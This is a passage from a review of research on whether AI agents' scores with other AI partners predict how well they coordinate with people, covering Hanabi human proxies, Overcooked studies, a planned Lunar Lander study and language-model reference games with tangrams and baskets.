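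Participants could press a button when their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43 percent of the presses that followed a played card, the agent already had enough information to tell that the card would not fit. Siu and colleagues suggest that the relatively high rate of such plays helps explain the low ratings of Other-Play and Any-Play. However, in games between machines, these plays made up 1.2 percent of each of those agents' moves, compared with 0.8 to 1.0 percent for the off-belief agents. That difference seems hard to notice in three games.

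They also estimate that discarding playable cards one percentage point more often would lower an agent's rating by nine points out of 35. Only RandomBot did this on more than about half a percent of its turns, so the estimate extends well beyond the data. The direction is still plausible, because a partner who discards a card that both players know would score a point looks careless or confused, whatever the final score.

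It is also hard to say what a good rating would be, because these participants played only with bots. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), which develops questionnaires to measure cooperation, includes a human benchmark. Each of its 94 Hanabi players had two games with another person, two with a rule-based bot called Piers, and two with an agent that had learned by playing with Piers.

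### Bots that imitate people

A human study that needs 241 participants to test eight agents is too expensive to repeat for every new training method. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore built four human proxies, two for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player, that any researcher can test an agent with over the internet. Each test consists of 1,000 games, and researchers have to register it in advance. The proxies stay on a private server so that nobody can train an agent to exploit them.

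To build the proxies, Dizdarević and colleagues started with their collection of more than 147,000 games by H-Group players. They trained neural networks to predict each player's next move from everything that player had seen so far. They also shuffled the colours in the records so the networks would not learn to treat red and blue differently.

Networks trained only to imitate human games are fragile. After one odd move, they face a position that rarely or never occurs in those games, so they have little to copy. When each network played with copies of itself, the two built for the two-player game lost all their lives in 11 and 18 percent of games, and the two built for the three-player game did so in 76 and 66 percent. People as skilled as the players in the human games would almost never lose all their lives.

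The networks then practised with copies of themselves by reinforcement learning. Left alone, this would have pulled them away from human habits, so Dizdarević and colleagues used a penalty much like the one that tied Diplodocus to human play in Diplomacy. Training minimised

(1 − λ) · L(π) + λ · D(τ ‖ π)

where π is the proxy's strategy, L(π) is the usual loss in reinforcement learning, which falls as the agent learns to score more, τ is the original imitation, D measures how far π has moved away from it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The two-player proxies used a λ of 0.3 and 0.2. After training they averaged 22.55 and 22.97 in self-play, close to the 23.09 of the two-player human games, and lost all their lives in no more than one game in a thousand.

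### How human the proxies are

Dizdarević and colleagues tested the proxies in several ways, including on how well they predicted moves in human games kept out of the training data. The two-player proxies' top guess matched the human's move 63 percent of the time. The pure imitations had scored 66 and 71 percent, so the extra training made the proxies slightly less humanlike by this measure. Several moves are often reasonable, and the human's move was among a proxy's top four guesses 95 percent of the time.

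They also compared how people and proxies played. When people could give a hint, they did so on 47 percent of their turns, and the two-player proxies did so on 45 and 48 percent. The proxies also had about as much information as people did about the cards they played. These measures are coarse, since two players could hint equally often but mean quite different things by their hints.

Pairing the proxies with the original imitations comes closer to testing conventions. They usually played well together, apart from some games in which the team lost all its points. To check that the penalty was responsible for the good play, Dizdarević and colleagues trained more networks from the same starting point without it. These soon lost the ability to play well even with their own copies, and did much worse with the proxies.

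A move-by-move review of one game gives the best idea of what a proxy is like as a partner. Most of the proxy's moves follow the H-Group's conventions. Some of its mistakes are the kind a person might make, such as a hint that was meant to save a valuable 2 but also pointed out a duplicate card. Others are stranger. Late in the game, one player should have played its blue 3 after its partner's hint, but it did something else three turns in a row.

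All of these checks compare the proxies with records of human play or with networks trained on those records. No person had played with a proxy in the 2025 paper, and Dizdarević and colleagues say that the ultimate validation requires live play. Live play could reveal errors that don't show up in the records. Both partners in the recorded games knew the H-Group's system, so the records contain little evidence of what such players do when a stranger's hints make no sense. Dizdarević and colleagues expect a proxy to detect when its partner uses another convention, because its moves depend on the history of the game. But a network can react to a strange history without reacting as a person would. Siu and colleagues say that agents trained on human games probably don't capture how people change their effort or strategy once they lose trust in a partner.

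The proxies also represent only experienced players who share a documented system, whereas the people in the earlier experiments ranged from complete beginners to experts and had no common system. An agent could do well with one group and badly with the other even if both tests were accurate.

### The 2025 leaderboard

Dizdarević and colleagues used these proxies to test eight agents that had not received the H-Group's rules. Some of the agents had learned from a small set of human games that the challenge makes public. A game scores zero if the team loses all its lives.

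| Agent | Public human games? | Average, two players | Median, two players | Average, three players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | No | 21.04 | 22 | – |
| **Trained to partner an imitation of people** | Yes | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 |
| **Fictitious Co-Play** | No | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 |
| **Other-Play** | No | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 |
| **Self-play tied to human play** | Yes | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 |
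| **Ordinary self-play** | No | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 |
| **DeepSeek-R1, a language model** | No | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 |
| **Imitation of people** | Yes | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 |

Two human proxies together averaged 22.76 in the two-player game, so off-belief learning scored within two points of them without any human data. This supports the first position, that an agent that avoids arbitrary codes should be easier for any stranger to play with. Off-belief learning also did well with live people in the study by Siu and colleagues, and no other method has done so well in both kinds of test.

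Other-Play's average score can mislead because most of its games went well but a large minority ended in complete failure. Its median of 19 is only three points below off-belief learning's, while its average is seven points lower. Other-Play would have ranked above Fictitious Co-Play by median. DeepSeek-R1's results are less certain than the rest because it played only 100 games in each setting.

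Adding a third player changes the order of the agents, even with the same game and the same kind of proxy. The language model comes first, and the agent trained to partner an imitation falls from second place to fourth. The overall winner is missing from this ranking because Dizdarević and colleagues had no trained off-belief agent for three players.

We can't tell from the leaderboard alone whether cross-play predicts success with the proxies. For some methods, Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one agent, so there were no agents from other seeds to pair it with. To compare the two rankings, we need a study that ran both tests on the same systems.

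### Two rankings of the same systems

Chirra and colleagues provide one. They paired agents from separate runs of eight systems, and then paired the agents with the two-player proxies and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program by members of the Hanabi community that follows the H-Group's basic conventions. Four of the systems use reinforcement learning. The other four are language models that wrote Hanabi-playing programs. (The same paper also tests agents that had the H-Group's rules, which is a different question.)

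Their scores can't be combined with the leaderboard's. Off-belief learning at level 4 averaged 21.04 with the proxies in the first paper and 19.70 in the second, although both papers count a lost game as zero. Chirra and colleagues averaged over four trained agents, which may explain some of the difference. All the scores below come from their paper.

The gap was largest for self-play with a large entropy bonus, which scored almost 13 points less with the proxies than with other seeds, and smallest for programs by Claude Fable 5.1, which scored only 0.16 points less. A developer who predicted scores with the proxies by subtracting a fixed number of points from each cross-play score would be badly wrong about at least one of them.

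A rank correlation shows how well the two orders agree overall. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Chirra and colleagues do not calculate it, so the working here is the present author's. The table gives each system's average score, with its rank in brackets, and the squared difference d² between its rank with other seeds and its rank with the human-like partner:

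| System | Other seeds | Proxies | d² | Will-Hanabi bot | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play, large entropy bonus** | 24.43 (1) | 11.64 (8) | 49 | 4.41 (7) | 36 |
| **Off-belief, level 6** | 24.32 (2) | 14.92 (6) | 16 | 5.56 (5) | 9 |
| **Off-belief, level 4** | 23.76 (3) | 19.70 (1) | 4 | 5.19 (6) | 9 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 19.50 (4) | 19.34 (2) | 4 | 14.87 (1) | 9 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 19.43 (5) | 17.02 (4) | 1 | 12.09 (3) | 4 |
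| **Claude Opus 5** | 19.35 (6) | 18.60 (3) | 9 | 12.38 (2) | 16 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 18.74 (7) | 15.53 (5) | 4 | 7.42 (4) | 9 |
| **Self-play, small entropy bonus** | 15.63 (8) | 13.60 (7) | 1 | 3.96 (8) | 0 |
| **Sum** | | | 88 | | 92 |

For n systems without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

With eight systems, the denominator is 8 × 63 = 504. The correlation between the order with other seeds and the order with the proxies is therefore

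1 − (6 × 88) / 504 = −0.05

and with the Will-Hanabi bot it is

1 − (6 × 92) / 504 = −0.10

Both are practically zero, so the ranking of these eight systems in inter-seed cross-play would not have helped a developer predict their ranking with human-like partners.

Eight systems are too few to show much beyond that. If they were a random sample, a rough 95 percent range for the true correlation with the proxies would run from about −0.7 to 0.7, so the correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative. Leaving out the system with the large entropy bonus raises the correlation from −0.05 to 0.43. The three best language models also score within 0.15 points of each other with other seeds, so chance could easily have changed their order.

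The systems are also not independent, since they fall into two groups. Among the four language models, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.8 with either human-like partner. Among the four reinforcement learning systems, it is −0.4 with the proxies and 0.4 with the Will-Hanabi bot. Cross-play might therefore be a better guide within a family of similar systems than between families. With only four systems, though, a correlation of 0.8 or more would occur by chance one time in six.

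The two groups also started with different knowledge. The reinforcement learning systems had no information about human play. The language models received no conventions for these tests, but they had learned from human writing, and they scored between 83 and 89 percent when Chirra and colleagues quizzed them on the H-Group's basic conventions. They could have used some of this knowledge in their programs unprompted, which would help them with human-like partners. Cross-play with other seeds would not show where that advantage came from.

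Even versions of the same method can rank differently with AI partners than with the proxies. Level 6 off-belief learning scored half a point higher than level 4 with other seeds but nearly five points lower with the proxies. The extra levels may not have caused this, because the two versions also used different learning algorithms. A developer who tracked only cross-play scores could have switched to the level 6 version without noticing that it did worse with the proxies.

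The systems also rank somewhat differently with the two stand-ins for people. The rank correlation between the order with the proxies and the order with the Will-Hanabi bot is 0.62, and one system accounts for most of the difference. Level 4 off-belief learning scored about the same as Claude Fable 5.1's programs with the proxies (19.70 and 19.34), but much lower with the Will-Hanabi bot (5.19 and 14.87). The proxies learned from people who mix conventions and make mistakes, so they may cope better with unconventional play than a program that applies the rules strictly. Which stand-in is closer to an actual H-Group player depends on how such players respond to a partner who ignores their conventions, which neither paper has tested.

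## Overcooked: why the results look more favourable

In Hanabi, an agent's scores with other AI agents (cross-play) poorly predicted how people rated it and how it scored with human-like bots. Cross-play appears to be a much better predictor in Overcooked. In most Overcooked studies with people, the agent that did best with unfamiliar AI partners also scored highest with people, and people usually liked it best. However, the agreement is mostly about which agent ranks first, and the original kitchens may require few conventions.

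### Studies with people

After their 2019 tests with a human proxy, Carroll and colleagues ran a study with 60 people. The agent that had trained with a model imitating people beat the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. The same agent had also done best with the proxy, but by wider margins, so the proxy predicted the agents' ranking better than their scores.

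Two years later, Strouse and colleagues found that an agent could work well with people without training on records of human play. Their Fictitious Co-Play agent, which trains with a varied collection of self-play agents, outscored an agent built using Carroll and colleagues' method, both with unfamiliar AI partners and with people. People also preferred it. This is strong evidence for the first position, because an agent that had learned nothing from people was a better partner for them than one that had learned from them.

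Both studies trained a separate agent for each kitchen. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied the kitchen instead of the partner. Their agent practised only with a copy of itself, in randomly generated kitchens. It had never seen the five standard kitchens, but when paired with agents from other seeds, it did better there than agents that had trained in those kitchens. Extra practice in each kitchen raised its scores further.

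Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, 40 for each of the two hardest kitchens. People scored highest with E3T, an agent that learns to predict its partner's next move and trains with a partner that makes some of its moves at random. The many-kitchen agents, which had done best in cross-play, scored lower than E3T but higher than Fictitious Co-Play. Yet people gave the many-kitchen agents the best ratings, and rated the version with extra practice significantly higher than E3T. These agents tended to move out of people's way even when this lowered the score.

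Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, tested an agent that tries to identify its partner's type. Their method, TALENTS, sorts recordings of AI players into types and trains the agent to respond to each one. During a game, the agent gives each type c a weight, which it updates after every move:

new w_c = (1 − α) · w_c · exp(−η · ℓ_c) / Z + α / K

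Here w_c is the old weight, ℓ_c is how badly type c predicted the partner's last move, and η sets how strongly a bad prediction counts. Z rescales the weights so they add up to 1, K is the number of types, and α is the share of the weight the agent spreads evenly over all types. With α at 0.4 and 11 types, no weight falls below about 4 percent, so the agent can switch quickly if its partner changes strategy. When the experimenters replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version without this even share scored lower in the second half.

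With 12 unfamiliar AI partners, TALENTS outscored both comparison agents in three of four kitchens. In the fourth, the cooks have strictly separate duties. The simplest agent, trained to do well with a whole population, scored 78.5 there to TALENTS's 56.6 when both had learned from the population used for the human study. That study had 119 participants and included this kitchen. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both other agents, but the scores combine three kitchens, so it is unclear whether it still trailed in this one. Participants rated TALENTS above the simplest agent on trust and on how smoothly the team worked, but not significantly above the other agent, GAMMA. A shorter paper by the same team, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), reports the same number of participants and identical test statistics, so both papers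 evidently describe one experiment.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* combines random kitchens with varied partners. Its agent, CECP, trains with six self-play agents saved at three stages of their training and learns to predict what the kitchen will look like a moment later. CECP ranked first when paired with other seeds, human proxies and the study's 73 participants. The participants found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the other agents, and said it got in their way less.

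*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) creates varied partners by penalising them for entering certain states, such as standing in a particular spot in the kitchen, so that they find other ways to do the job. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, covering seven agents in five kitchens. The state-blocking agent again came first with both AI partners and people, and had the fewest collisions per delivery.

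The table compares first places in the six studies:

| Study | People | Best with AI partners | Highest score with people | Best rated by people | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Carroll and colleagues** | 60 | Trained with an imitation of people | The same in three kitchens, about level in two | – | None clear |
| **Strouse and colleagues** | 114 | Fictitious Co-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | None |
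| **Jha and colleagues** | 80 | Many kitchens, with extra practice | E3T | Many kitchens, with or without extra practice | **Yes, in score** |
| **Li and colleagues** | 119 | TALENTS, except in one kitchen | TALENTS | TALENTS, but not clearly ahead of GAMMA | None overall |
| **Kang and colleagues** | 40 | State blocking | State blocking | State blocking | **Yes, below first place** |
| ***Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*** | 73 | CECP | CECP | CECP on adaptability, frustration and interference | None at the top |

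The studies used different kinds of AI partners. Carroll and colleagues used a human proxy that had learned from people, so their result is weak evidence about cross-play between agents that had not.

### Below first place

In all six studies, the method that did best with AI partners was the researchers' own. Few teams would run a human study of a method that had failed with AI partners, and a method that did well with AI partners but failed with people might never be published. In published papers, the same method would therefore tend to come first with both AI partners and people, even if cross-play were a fairly poor predictor of how agents rank with people. The ranking of the other agents is less prone to this bias because the researchers had less at stake in it.

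Kang and colleagues give enough figures to compare that order for six agents. The table shows each agent's average cross-play score over the five kitchens and the average number of soups it delivered per game with people, with ranks in brackets.

| Agent | Partners in training | Score with other seeds | Soups with people | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State blocking** | Copies, some of which avoid certain states | 278.6 (1) | 2.9 (1) | None |
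| **Fictitious Co-Play** | Self-play agents at several stages | 223.8 (2) | 1.4 (4=) | **Down** |
| **Ordinary self-play** | Copies | 153.8 (3) | 1.2 (6) | **Down** |
| **GAMMA** | Partners from a generative model | 153.4 (4) | 1.4 (4=) | None |
| **E3T** | Copies that sometimes move at random | 126.4 (5) | 2.6 (2) | **Up** |
| **Maximum Entropy Population** | A population rewarded for variety | 107.6 (6) | 2.1 (3) | **Up** |

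The six agents form 15 pairs. In one pair, both agents delivered the same number of soups when partnered with people. In the other 14, the agent with the higher cross-play score delivered more soups with people only seven times, which is no better than chance. Cross-play scores correctly predicted the better partner in all five pairs that include the state-blocking agent, but in only two of the other nine.

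One kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, accounts for part of this. Each cook there can make soup without much help, and ordinary self-play agents scored 500 with their own copies and 499 with agents from other seeds. If the cross-play average excludes this kitchen, self-play ranks last, as it did with people, and the number of reversals falls from seven to five. The comparison is imperfect because the human figures still include all five kitchens.

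Even the ranking of methods by how well their agents coordinate with other agents can change between laboratories. The many-kitchen agents of Jha and colleagues had higher cross-play scores than Fictitious Co-Play in their own tests. When Kang and colleagues trained both methods, Fictitious Co-Play averaged 223.8 and the many-kitchen method 155.6. The two teams trained Fictitious Co-Play for very different lengths of time, which may explain the difference, but a developer relying on published rankings could conclude that either method is better.

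E3T's rise is more interesting because it happened in both studies. E3T also did well in a smaller test by Li and colleagues, where the AI partners had been rewarded for different habits, such as washing plates or avoiding the grill. It averaged 549, behind TALENTS at 606 but far ahead of GAMMA at 374. E3T seems to do poorly with agents trained by the same method with different random seeds, but well with more varied partners, including people.

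E3T may do well with people because it trains with a partner that sometimes moves at random. Such a partner drops things in odd places and blocks the way, as a beginner might, whereas a fully trained agent from another seed rarely does. The state-blocking agent also trains with random moves and learns to predict its partner's actions, two techniques that Kang and colleagues took from E3T. The two agents that did best with people in their study were therefore both prepared for erratic partners, which is useful but different from knowing or forming a convention.

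### Unfamiliar states

Gessler, Dizdarević and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that the original game hardly tests conventions. They attribute most failures to self-play agents seeing too few of the possible kitchen situations in training. A new partner soon creates an unfamiliar situation, and the agent then plays badly even if the two players' conventions don't conflict.

Suppose two cooks work on opposite sides of a counter, and one has to pass onions to the other. An agent has trained with a copy of itself that always leaves them at the left end. A new partner leaves one at the right end, in plain view. Anyone who understood the task would walk over and pick it up, but the agent has never seen an onion there and may stand still. In Hanabi, by contrast, a player who misreads a hint can't tell what the partner meant by looking at the cards.

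To test their explanation, Gessler and colleagues added states to the training that an agent might encounter with an unknown partner. Agents from independent training runs then coordinated successfully in the original kitchens. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures came largely from training that covered too few states, rather than from a harder coordination problem, and that the original game is unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination.

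The many-kitchen agents fit this explanation because they too improved with unfamiliar partners without training with any. Jha and colleagues also mapped where agents went in a kitchen with a counter in the middle. One self-play agent had learned to circle clockwise and another anticlockwise, and they struggled together because each forced the other into places it seldom visited. A many-kitchen agent spread its visits more evenly, though most were near the pots and ingredients, and it could work with either self-play agent.

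Which way to circle and which end of the counter to use are both conventions. The two explanations overlap because an agent that has practised from every position has, in effect, learned to cope with the results of other people's conventions. This works in Overcooked because those results are visible. A person who meets an agent coming the other way can turn round, losing a second or two.

Arbitrary choices matter more in some simpler games. In one of Kang and colleagues' tests, four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each go to a different one of four goals, which they can do in 24 ways. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 987 with their own copies but 236 with agents from other seeds. In the five Overcooked kitchens, their self-play and cross-play scores barely differed, by 19 points at most. The comparison isn't exact, because the grid game has four players instead of two. The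 state-blocking agent scored 957 with other seeds on the grid, so variety in training can solve this problem if it covers enough of the possible choices.

Varying only the surroundings is less effective. Jha and colleagues had two agents start on opposite sides of a grid, where they earned points when each stood on a different green square. Agents trained with random starting positions and goals reached 0.931 of the maximum with partners trained from other random seeds, close to the 0.955 that a perfect partner would reach. Jha and colleagues then added a pair of pink squares that worked equally well, which raised the number of solutions from two to four. The score fell by more than half, to 0.404, though they describe the loss as slight.

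*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports a similar problem in a game where two agents must meet at one of two goals. The many-kitchen method, adapted to this game, handled new goal positions well but lost points with new partners. When both were new, it scored about half as much as CECP, which had trained with a variety of partners. The paper also found that CECP's internal state reveals how well trained its partner is. In one kitchen, CECP completed a soup alone when its partner was a beginner, but left the last onion to a more experienced partner. According to the paper, this state captures general skill rather than what a particular partner intends to do next.

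Much of what carries over to people in Overcooked is probably of this kind. An agent that knows what to do in any position, keeps out of the way and allows for a clumsy partner will work well with most people, whatever their habits. Cross-play can measure some of these abilities, which would explain why it predicts success with people better here than in Hanabi. It may not do so in a task where people rely on a shared code.

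### Kitchens that require a convention

Gessler and colleagues designed the new version of the game to make such a code matter. The cooks see only part of the kitchen, the order changes at random, and in some kitchens only one cook can see it. That cook could signal the order by standing in a certain place, but this works only if the partner knows the code. In some kitchens, the cook can instead press a button that displays the order for a small fee. Alice has a similar choice in the signalling game, between the free light and the costly barrier. Other kitchens lack this safe option, so the partners have to settle on a code while they play.

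Gessler and colleagues found that broad coverage of states was no longer enough in these kitchens, because an agent can recognise every position and still be unable to tell which soup its partner needs. Fictitious Co-Play had done very well in the original game, but it scored close to zero with partners trained from other seeds in a kitchen where the players have to settle on a code during play.

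Chirra and colleagues had language models write programs, which did far better in that kitchen, even across separate runs of the same model. A program can spell out how to settle on a code, such as by trying one soup and changing the signal if it turns out to be wrong, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent has to discover such a procedure by trial and error.

No people took part in these tests. Two runs of one model might succeed because they choose the same signals by default, much as copies of a language model can share a preference for one letter of the alphabet. Or their programs might adapt to a partner, which could also help a person. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right. Testing the programs with people would show this, especially if those people started with a different code, because a program that relied on a shared default would keep delivering the wrong soup.

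### A planned test with 100 people

Most of these human studies were designed to show that a new method works, and their evidence about cross-play is a by-product. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (October 2026) describes a planned study to test cross-play itself. The study has ethical approval, but the paper contains no results for agents paired with people.

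The game is Lunar Lander, in which two partners land a spacecraft. The agent controls the main engine and the person controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. One hundred people will play 20 games by themselves, 20 with each of four types of agent, and 20 more by themselves. They will also rank the agents by preference. For each type, the researchers will use ten separately trained agents, each paired with ten people, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky training run.

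The four types differ in their training partners. One type trains with "constrained" partners, which have human-like reaction times and can't perceive small changes in speed or tilt. The others train with a population of agents, with Fictitious Co-Play partners, or with a single partner that learns alongside them. The researchers have already tested all four with AI partners that none of them had met, with these average scores:

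| Agent's training partners | With new partners of the same kind | With the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained** | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| **Population** | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| **Fictitious Co-Play** | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| **Single partner** | 242.7 | 222.7 |

The agent trained with constrained partners comes last in the first column and first in the second. Much of this is due to the test, because constrained partners are the hardest for every agent, and only this agent is paired with them in the first column. When the researchers compared pairs of agents on partners that neither had trained with, the first three agents scored about the same. The agent trained with a single partner scored 27.5 points lower than the one trained with constrained partners.

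Cross-play therefore firmly predicts only that the agent trained with a single partner will do worse in the human study than the one trained with constrained partners. If people do better with one of the first three agents than with the other two, cross-play will have missed a difference, but it won't have ranked the agents in the wrong order.

The study will also provide more evidence about timing than about conventions. The game fixes in advance who controls what, and the partners mainly have to respond to each other quickly enough. In a pilot, 20 people playing alone pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, compared with 6.12 times for ordinary agents and 1.62 times for constrained agents. An agent used to playing with ordinary agents could have trouble with a person even if both followed the same conventions.

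## Language models: is agreement between two machines the kind people reach?

Unlike the agents in Hanabi and Overcooked, language models can describe something, find out that the description failed and try another. They could therefore settle on a name with a partner, as the Stanford students did with tangrams.

In three studies from 2026, researchers compared pairs of models with pairs of people in games of this kind. Nearly all the machine pairs were two copies of one model, so most of the machine scores are self-play scores. The copies have the same training, but they don't behave identically, because each picks its words partly at random and sees the game from its own side.

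Slightly older models could hardly play such games. In *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game*, five models that could process images played six rounds with partners of their own kind. They identified 10 to 30 percent of the figures and barely improved, while people's accuracy rose from 78 to 96 percent.

### Tangrams with GPT-5

Jones and colleagues ran their first experiment in October 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-5 and 109 undergraduates. Each pair worked with the same ten tangrams for 50 turns. On each turn, the director described one figure in a message and the matcher chose a figure, then both saw the target and the matcher's choice. The partners swapped roles after every turn, and each figure came up once in every block of ten turns. The students didn't know whether their partner was a person or a model.

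| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per message, first block | Words per message, last block | Lexical overlap, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 | 0.43 |
| **Two copies of GPT-5** | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 | about 0.86 |
| **A person and GPT-5** | 54% | about 70% | – | about 30 | 0.30 |

The machine pairs started far behind the human pairs but reached 86 percent accuracy in the second block and 99 percent by the fourth, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing. When GPT-5 played with a person, the pair still got about three figures in ten wrong at the end. A developer who saw only the machine pairs' scores would have wrongly expected GPT-5 to be an excellent partner for people.

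Jones and colleagues calculated overlap by dividing the number of words that two successive descriptions shared by the number of distinct words across both. If a pair shortens "a dancer leaping to the right" to "leaping dancer", both words come from the earlier description, but the overlap is only 2/6, or 0.33. Shortening descriptions therefore lowers the score, which partly explains why the human pairs scored half as much as the machine pairs. Shortening can't explain why the mixed pairs scored lower than the human pairs, because the mixed pairs ended with much longer messages.

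People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. Jones and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify each description as an analogy (such as "the ice skater"), a geometric description of the shapes in the figure, or a combination of the two. In human pairs, 68 percent were analogies and 12 percent were geometric. In machine pairs, 5 percent were analogies, 38 percent were geometric and 57 percent were combinations. In mixed pairs, the person often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt.

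Human directors tended to keep more of a description if it had worked the last time, whether their partner was a person or GPT-5. GPT-5 did the same when directing a copy of itself, but Jones and colleagues found no such effect when it directed a person. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, which may have made it harder to arrive at short names.

### A prompt that imitates people

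Some of these differences are stylistic, and instructions can change a model's style. For a second experiment, Jones and colleagues wrote a "humanlike" prompt that told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its messages very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They refined the prompt in games between two copies of the model until the descriptions resembled human ones. They then tested it with new participants, in 39 games with the new prompt, 39 with the original and 32 between two people.

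The prompt changed GPT-5's style. When it played with people, messages were about as short as in games between two people, and 53 percent of the descriptions were analogies. GPT-5 also began to keep more of a description after it had worked. Of the people who played with it, 59 percent thought their partner was human, compared with 12 percent under the original prompt and 84 percent of those who had human partners.

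Accuracy also improved, though the evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.04), and the rise in lexical overlap could be due to chance. Mixed pairs still did clearly worse than human pairs on both measures, so long messages and a failure to build on success can't fully explain why people and GPT-5 did badly together.

Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt had very high accuracy and overlap, and their messages were as concise as people's. These games come from the prompt's development, not the registered experiment, but they resemble the tests a developer would run. The developer would have seen short, stable, accurate names in every test between machines, and would have learned that people didn't share those names only from the human study.

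### Baskets with GPT-5.2

Zeng and colleagues used a task closer to the original tangram experiments. The director saw 12 baskets in a set order, and the matcher had to pick them out of 18 and arrange them the same way. They could exchange unlimited typed messages. The pair kept the same roles for four rounds, with the same baskets in a new order each time. The model was GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off so that it would reply quickly.

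Jones and colleagues' partners took turns directing, so their accuracy figure for mixed pairs combines two different situations. Zeng and colleagues separated these by testing all four combinations of roles, with 89 pairs in total:

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| **GPT-5.2** | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
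| **Person** | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) |
| **GPT-5.2** | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |

Machine pairs did better than human pairs in the first round but fell to 77 percent by the fourth. With GPT-5.2 as director and a person as matcher, the fitted decline was about 46 points over the session. Testing the model with a copy of itself would have revealed a problem, but not how badly a person would do when paired with it.

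Much of this decline came from the director losing track of which basket to describe. After the first round, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets out of order or described one that wasn't the target. In one session a matcher objected that the basket "was already placed", and the model replied that this was correct. Mistakes like that have little to do with conventions, but GPT-5.2 also kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked, and its lexical overlap with human matchers fell sharply in the last two rounds.

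The machine pairs were also very wordy. Their referring expressions contained about 446 content words in the first round, or 37 per basket, and the same number in the last. The matcher typically repeated the director's whole description and asked for confirmation, where a human matcher wrote "got it". These pairs reused at least 60 percent of their words from round to round, but mostly because the long descriptions hardly changed.

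When a person directed GPT-5.2, the pair needed more words and turns than any other combination. In one exchange about a rabbit-shaped basket, the person did most of the adapting. The model asked whether the basket had little feet, and by the third round the person was mentioning the feet unprompted. In the fourth round the person called it the front-facing rabbit with feet. The model confirmed this but brought back "red eyes", a detail the person had just dropped.

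People noticed the difference, rating human partners above 4 out of 5 on average for capability, helpfulness, understanding and adaptability, and GPT-5.2 about 2.5 to 3.2. Human matchers paired with an AI director gave their lowest rating, 2.12, to how much the collaboration had improved over time.

### Pairing models from different developers

Zeng and colleagues also ran a small follow-up in which GPT-5.2 played with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It is the only cross-play between models in these three studies. The table gives the percentage of baskets placed correctly, with the main experiment's machine pairs for comparison:

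| Pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two copies of GPT-5.2** | 92 | 90 | 84 | 77 |
| **GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro** | 92 | 71 | 75 | 50 |
| **The same, with roles swapped** | 83 | 83 | 75 | 50 |
| **GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5** | 25 | 42 | 50 | 8 |
| **The same, with roles swapped** | 33 | 50 | 50 | 63 |

Zeng and colleagues ran each mixed pairing at most twice, so each of those percentages covers only 12 or 24 baskets. The follow-up also has no pairs of two Claudes or two Geminis, so it doesn't show whether Claude was poor at the task or was good at it but incompatible with GPT-5.2. The pairs with Claude did badly in the first round, before the partners had any history to draw on, so a failure to build up shared names can't explain that result.

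Even so, GPT-5.2's decline with human matchers looks more like its steep decline with Gemini than its decline with its own copies. A developer who tested the model with Gemini would at least have had more reason to worry. With one or two runs per pairing, this is only a hint that cross-play between developers' models would predict coordination with people better than self-play does.

### Why the two studies disagree about machine pairs

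Machine pairs improved to 99 percent in one study and fell to 77 percent in the other. The two experiments differed in many ways:

| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Objects** | Ten tangrams | 12 baskets, among 18 for the matcher |
| **Roles** | Swapped after every turn | Fixed |
| **Replies from the matcher** | None | Unlimited |
| **Feedback** | After every description | After every 12 baskets |
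| **Descriptions of each object** | Five | Four |
| **Model and reasoning effort** | GPT-5, low | GPT-5.2, none |

Feedback after every turn gave both copies of GPT-5 a clear record of which figure each description referred to. The copies also swapped roles, so each one received the other's description of a figure and might soon have to describe that figure itself. When roles are fixed, the director sees its partner's wording only in questions and confirmations. The basket task also requires the partners to keep track of a sequence, which GPT-5.2 did badly.

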